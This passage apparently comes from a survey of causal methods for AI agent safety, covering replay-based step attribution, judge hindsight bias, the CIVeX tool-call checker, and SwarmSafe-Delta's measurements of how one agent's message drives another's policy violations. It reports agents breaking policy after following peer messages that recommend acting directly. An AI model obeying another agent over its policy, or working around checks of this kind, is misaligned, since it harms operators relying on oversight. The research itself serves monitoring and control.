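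Context compaction, in which software shortens the history to fit the model's input limit, can break the first assumption. When the log doesn't show what remained in the agent's context, He and colleagues treat the missing information as a hidden confounder, though none of their runs involved compaction. An operator can probably avoid the problem by logging the model's exact input at every step, including any summary.

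Even when the assumptions hold, the effects may be too small to measure. He and colleagues studied an agent that searches code for the files it needs to change, and estimated 190 step effects from 1,901 replays. Only 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the explained variation in the replayed outcomes came from the task, not from the position or type of step. The agent found all the required files in 94% of the full set of tasks, which left little room for a single step to change the outcome. Effects on rare safety failures would probably be hard to measure for the same reason.

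Asking a judge which step caused a failure takes fewer resources, but the judge usually sees what happened afterwards. He and colleagues gave the same judge 70 runs twice, first in full with the outcome and then with only the first 60%. The judge picked a later step in 59 cases when it had the whole run, and the average shift was 54% of the run's length. They attribute this to the judge using consequences of the step it is assessing, which resembles adjusting for a variable that the action affects. Part of the shift is automatic because the judge can't pick a step it hasn't been shown, and picking at random would produce an average shift of about 20% of the run.

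### Checking each tool call before it runs

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes software that checks a tool call's likely effect before the agent makes it. The operator supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and marks any hidden common causes on it. If the graph implies that past data can reveal the effect, CIVeX estimates it and allows the call only if the lower confidence limit is high enough and the cost is acceptable. If the data can't reveal the effect, CIVeX requests an experiment when the call is cheap and reversible, and otherwise does not act.

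The main evidence comes from 1,890 synthetic cases that Rovai generated from simulated workflows, such as restarting a service or changing a database. In 840 of them, a hidden confounder was strong enough to make harmful calls look beneficial and vice versa. CIVeX allowed no harmful calls in any of the 1,890 cases. In the 840 confounded cases, its average utility was 2.23, compared with 2.76 for a method given the true effects and 0.99 for refusing every call.

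Without experiments, CIVeX also scored 0.99 on the difficult cases. Its whole gain over refusing everything therefore came from simulated data in which the action was chosen at random. The simulator supplied these ideal experiments on request.

The zero also depends on the graph. In the difficult cases, the graph marked the hidden confounding, so CIVeX could detect that the ordinary data were not enough. Rovai also tested incorrect graphs by removing recorded confounders, but replaced each one with a mark for a hidden cause, which makes CIVeX more conservative. Leaving out a confounder without marking a hidden cause would be more dangerous, and seems more likely in practice.

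Rovai also tried CIVeX on a partly simulated data set and on real logs from an online retailer, but neither recorded the behavior of language agents. The method assumes overlap and no interference. It also considers each call separately, although a call that is safe by itself can lead to a state in which the next call is unsafe.

### When agents affect each other

Agents that work together usually violate the assumption of no interference. If agent 1 sends agent 2 a message, an action on agent 1 can change what agent 2 does. Agent i's outcome is then Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), which depends on the actions applied to all n agents. Unconfoundedness and overlap for agent i's own action are therefore not enough to estimate the effect of acting on all of them.

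*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much one message can change an agent's action. Zhu ran the earlier agents in a team once and saved their messages. The last agent, which would carry out the task, then got the real message, no message or an uninformative placebo in the same format. That agent could check that a required condition was met before acting, act directly or do nothing. Everything before the message was delivered was identical, so differences could come only from the message or from random sampling.

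The table shows the results for teams of four on tasks where the last agent could find a safe option without help. It covers 48 tasks, four models and five repetitions.

| What the last agent received | Policy violations when the condition was not met | Tasks completed when it was met |
|---|---|---|
| Real message | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Placebo | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| No message | 1.0% | 55.9% |

Hiding the message prevented nearly all violations, partly because the last agent then did less. On another 12 tasks, the last agent needed information from the message to proceed safely, and the real message raised the share of tasks completed safely from 14.6% to 88.7%. Zhu built these dependencies into the tasks, so the results don't show how often real messages help or harm.

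The content of the message explains most of the difference. In a follow-up, 219 messages recommended acting directly. The last agent broke the policy in 218 of those cases with the original message and in 21 with a neutral replacement. Another 713 messages recommended checking the condition first, and these led to no violations with the original message and 39 with the replacement. "Delivering the message" is therefore not one well-defined action. Its average effect depends on the mix of recommendations, which varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting directly, and its messages caused no additional violations.

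Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, for instance by editing the same code or using the same database. Suppose ten agents share a code base, and an agent's safe-response probability is

0.70 + 0.10 × (1 if someone reviews its tool calls) + 0.15 × (share of the other agents under review).

Reviewing every agent would make 95% of responses safe, compared with 70% if no agents were reviewed. If a separate coin flip decides whether each agent is reviewed, the reviewed agents are safe 87.5% of the time and the others 77.5%. This experiment shows a gain of 10 points instead of 25, because the unreviewed agents also benefit from cleaner code. The bias can go the other way, for example if the same few people do all the reviews and spend less time watching the unreviewed agents.

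The operator can instead randomize whole code bases, so that agents sharing one either all get reviews or all go without. This gives the correct +25 points, but 1,000 agents in groups of ten then provide only 100 independent units. Restarting one agent for a replay also doesn't reproduce its original situation if other agents have since changed the environment.

To measure the spillover as well, the operator can vary the share of agents under review, perhaps 20% in some code bases and 80% in others. Unreviewed agents would be safe 73% of the time in the first group and 83% in the second, and the difference would come from the review of other agents.
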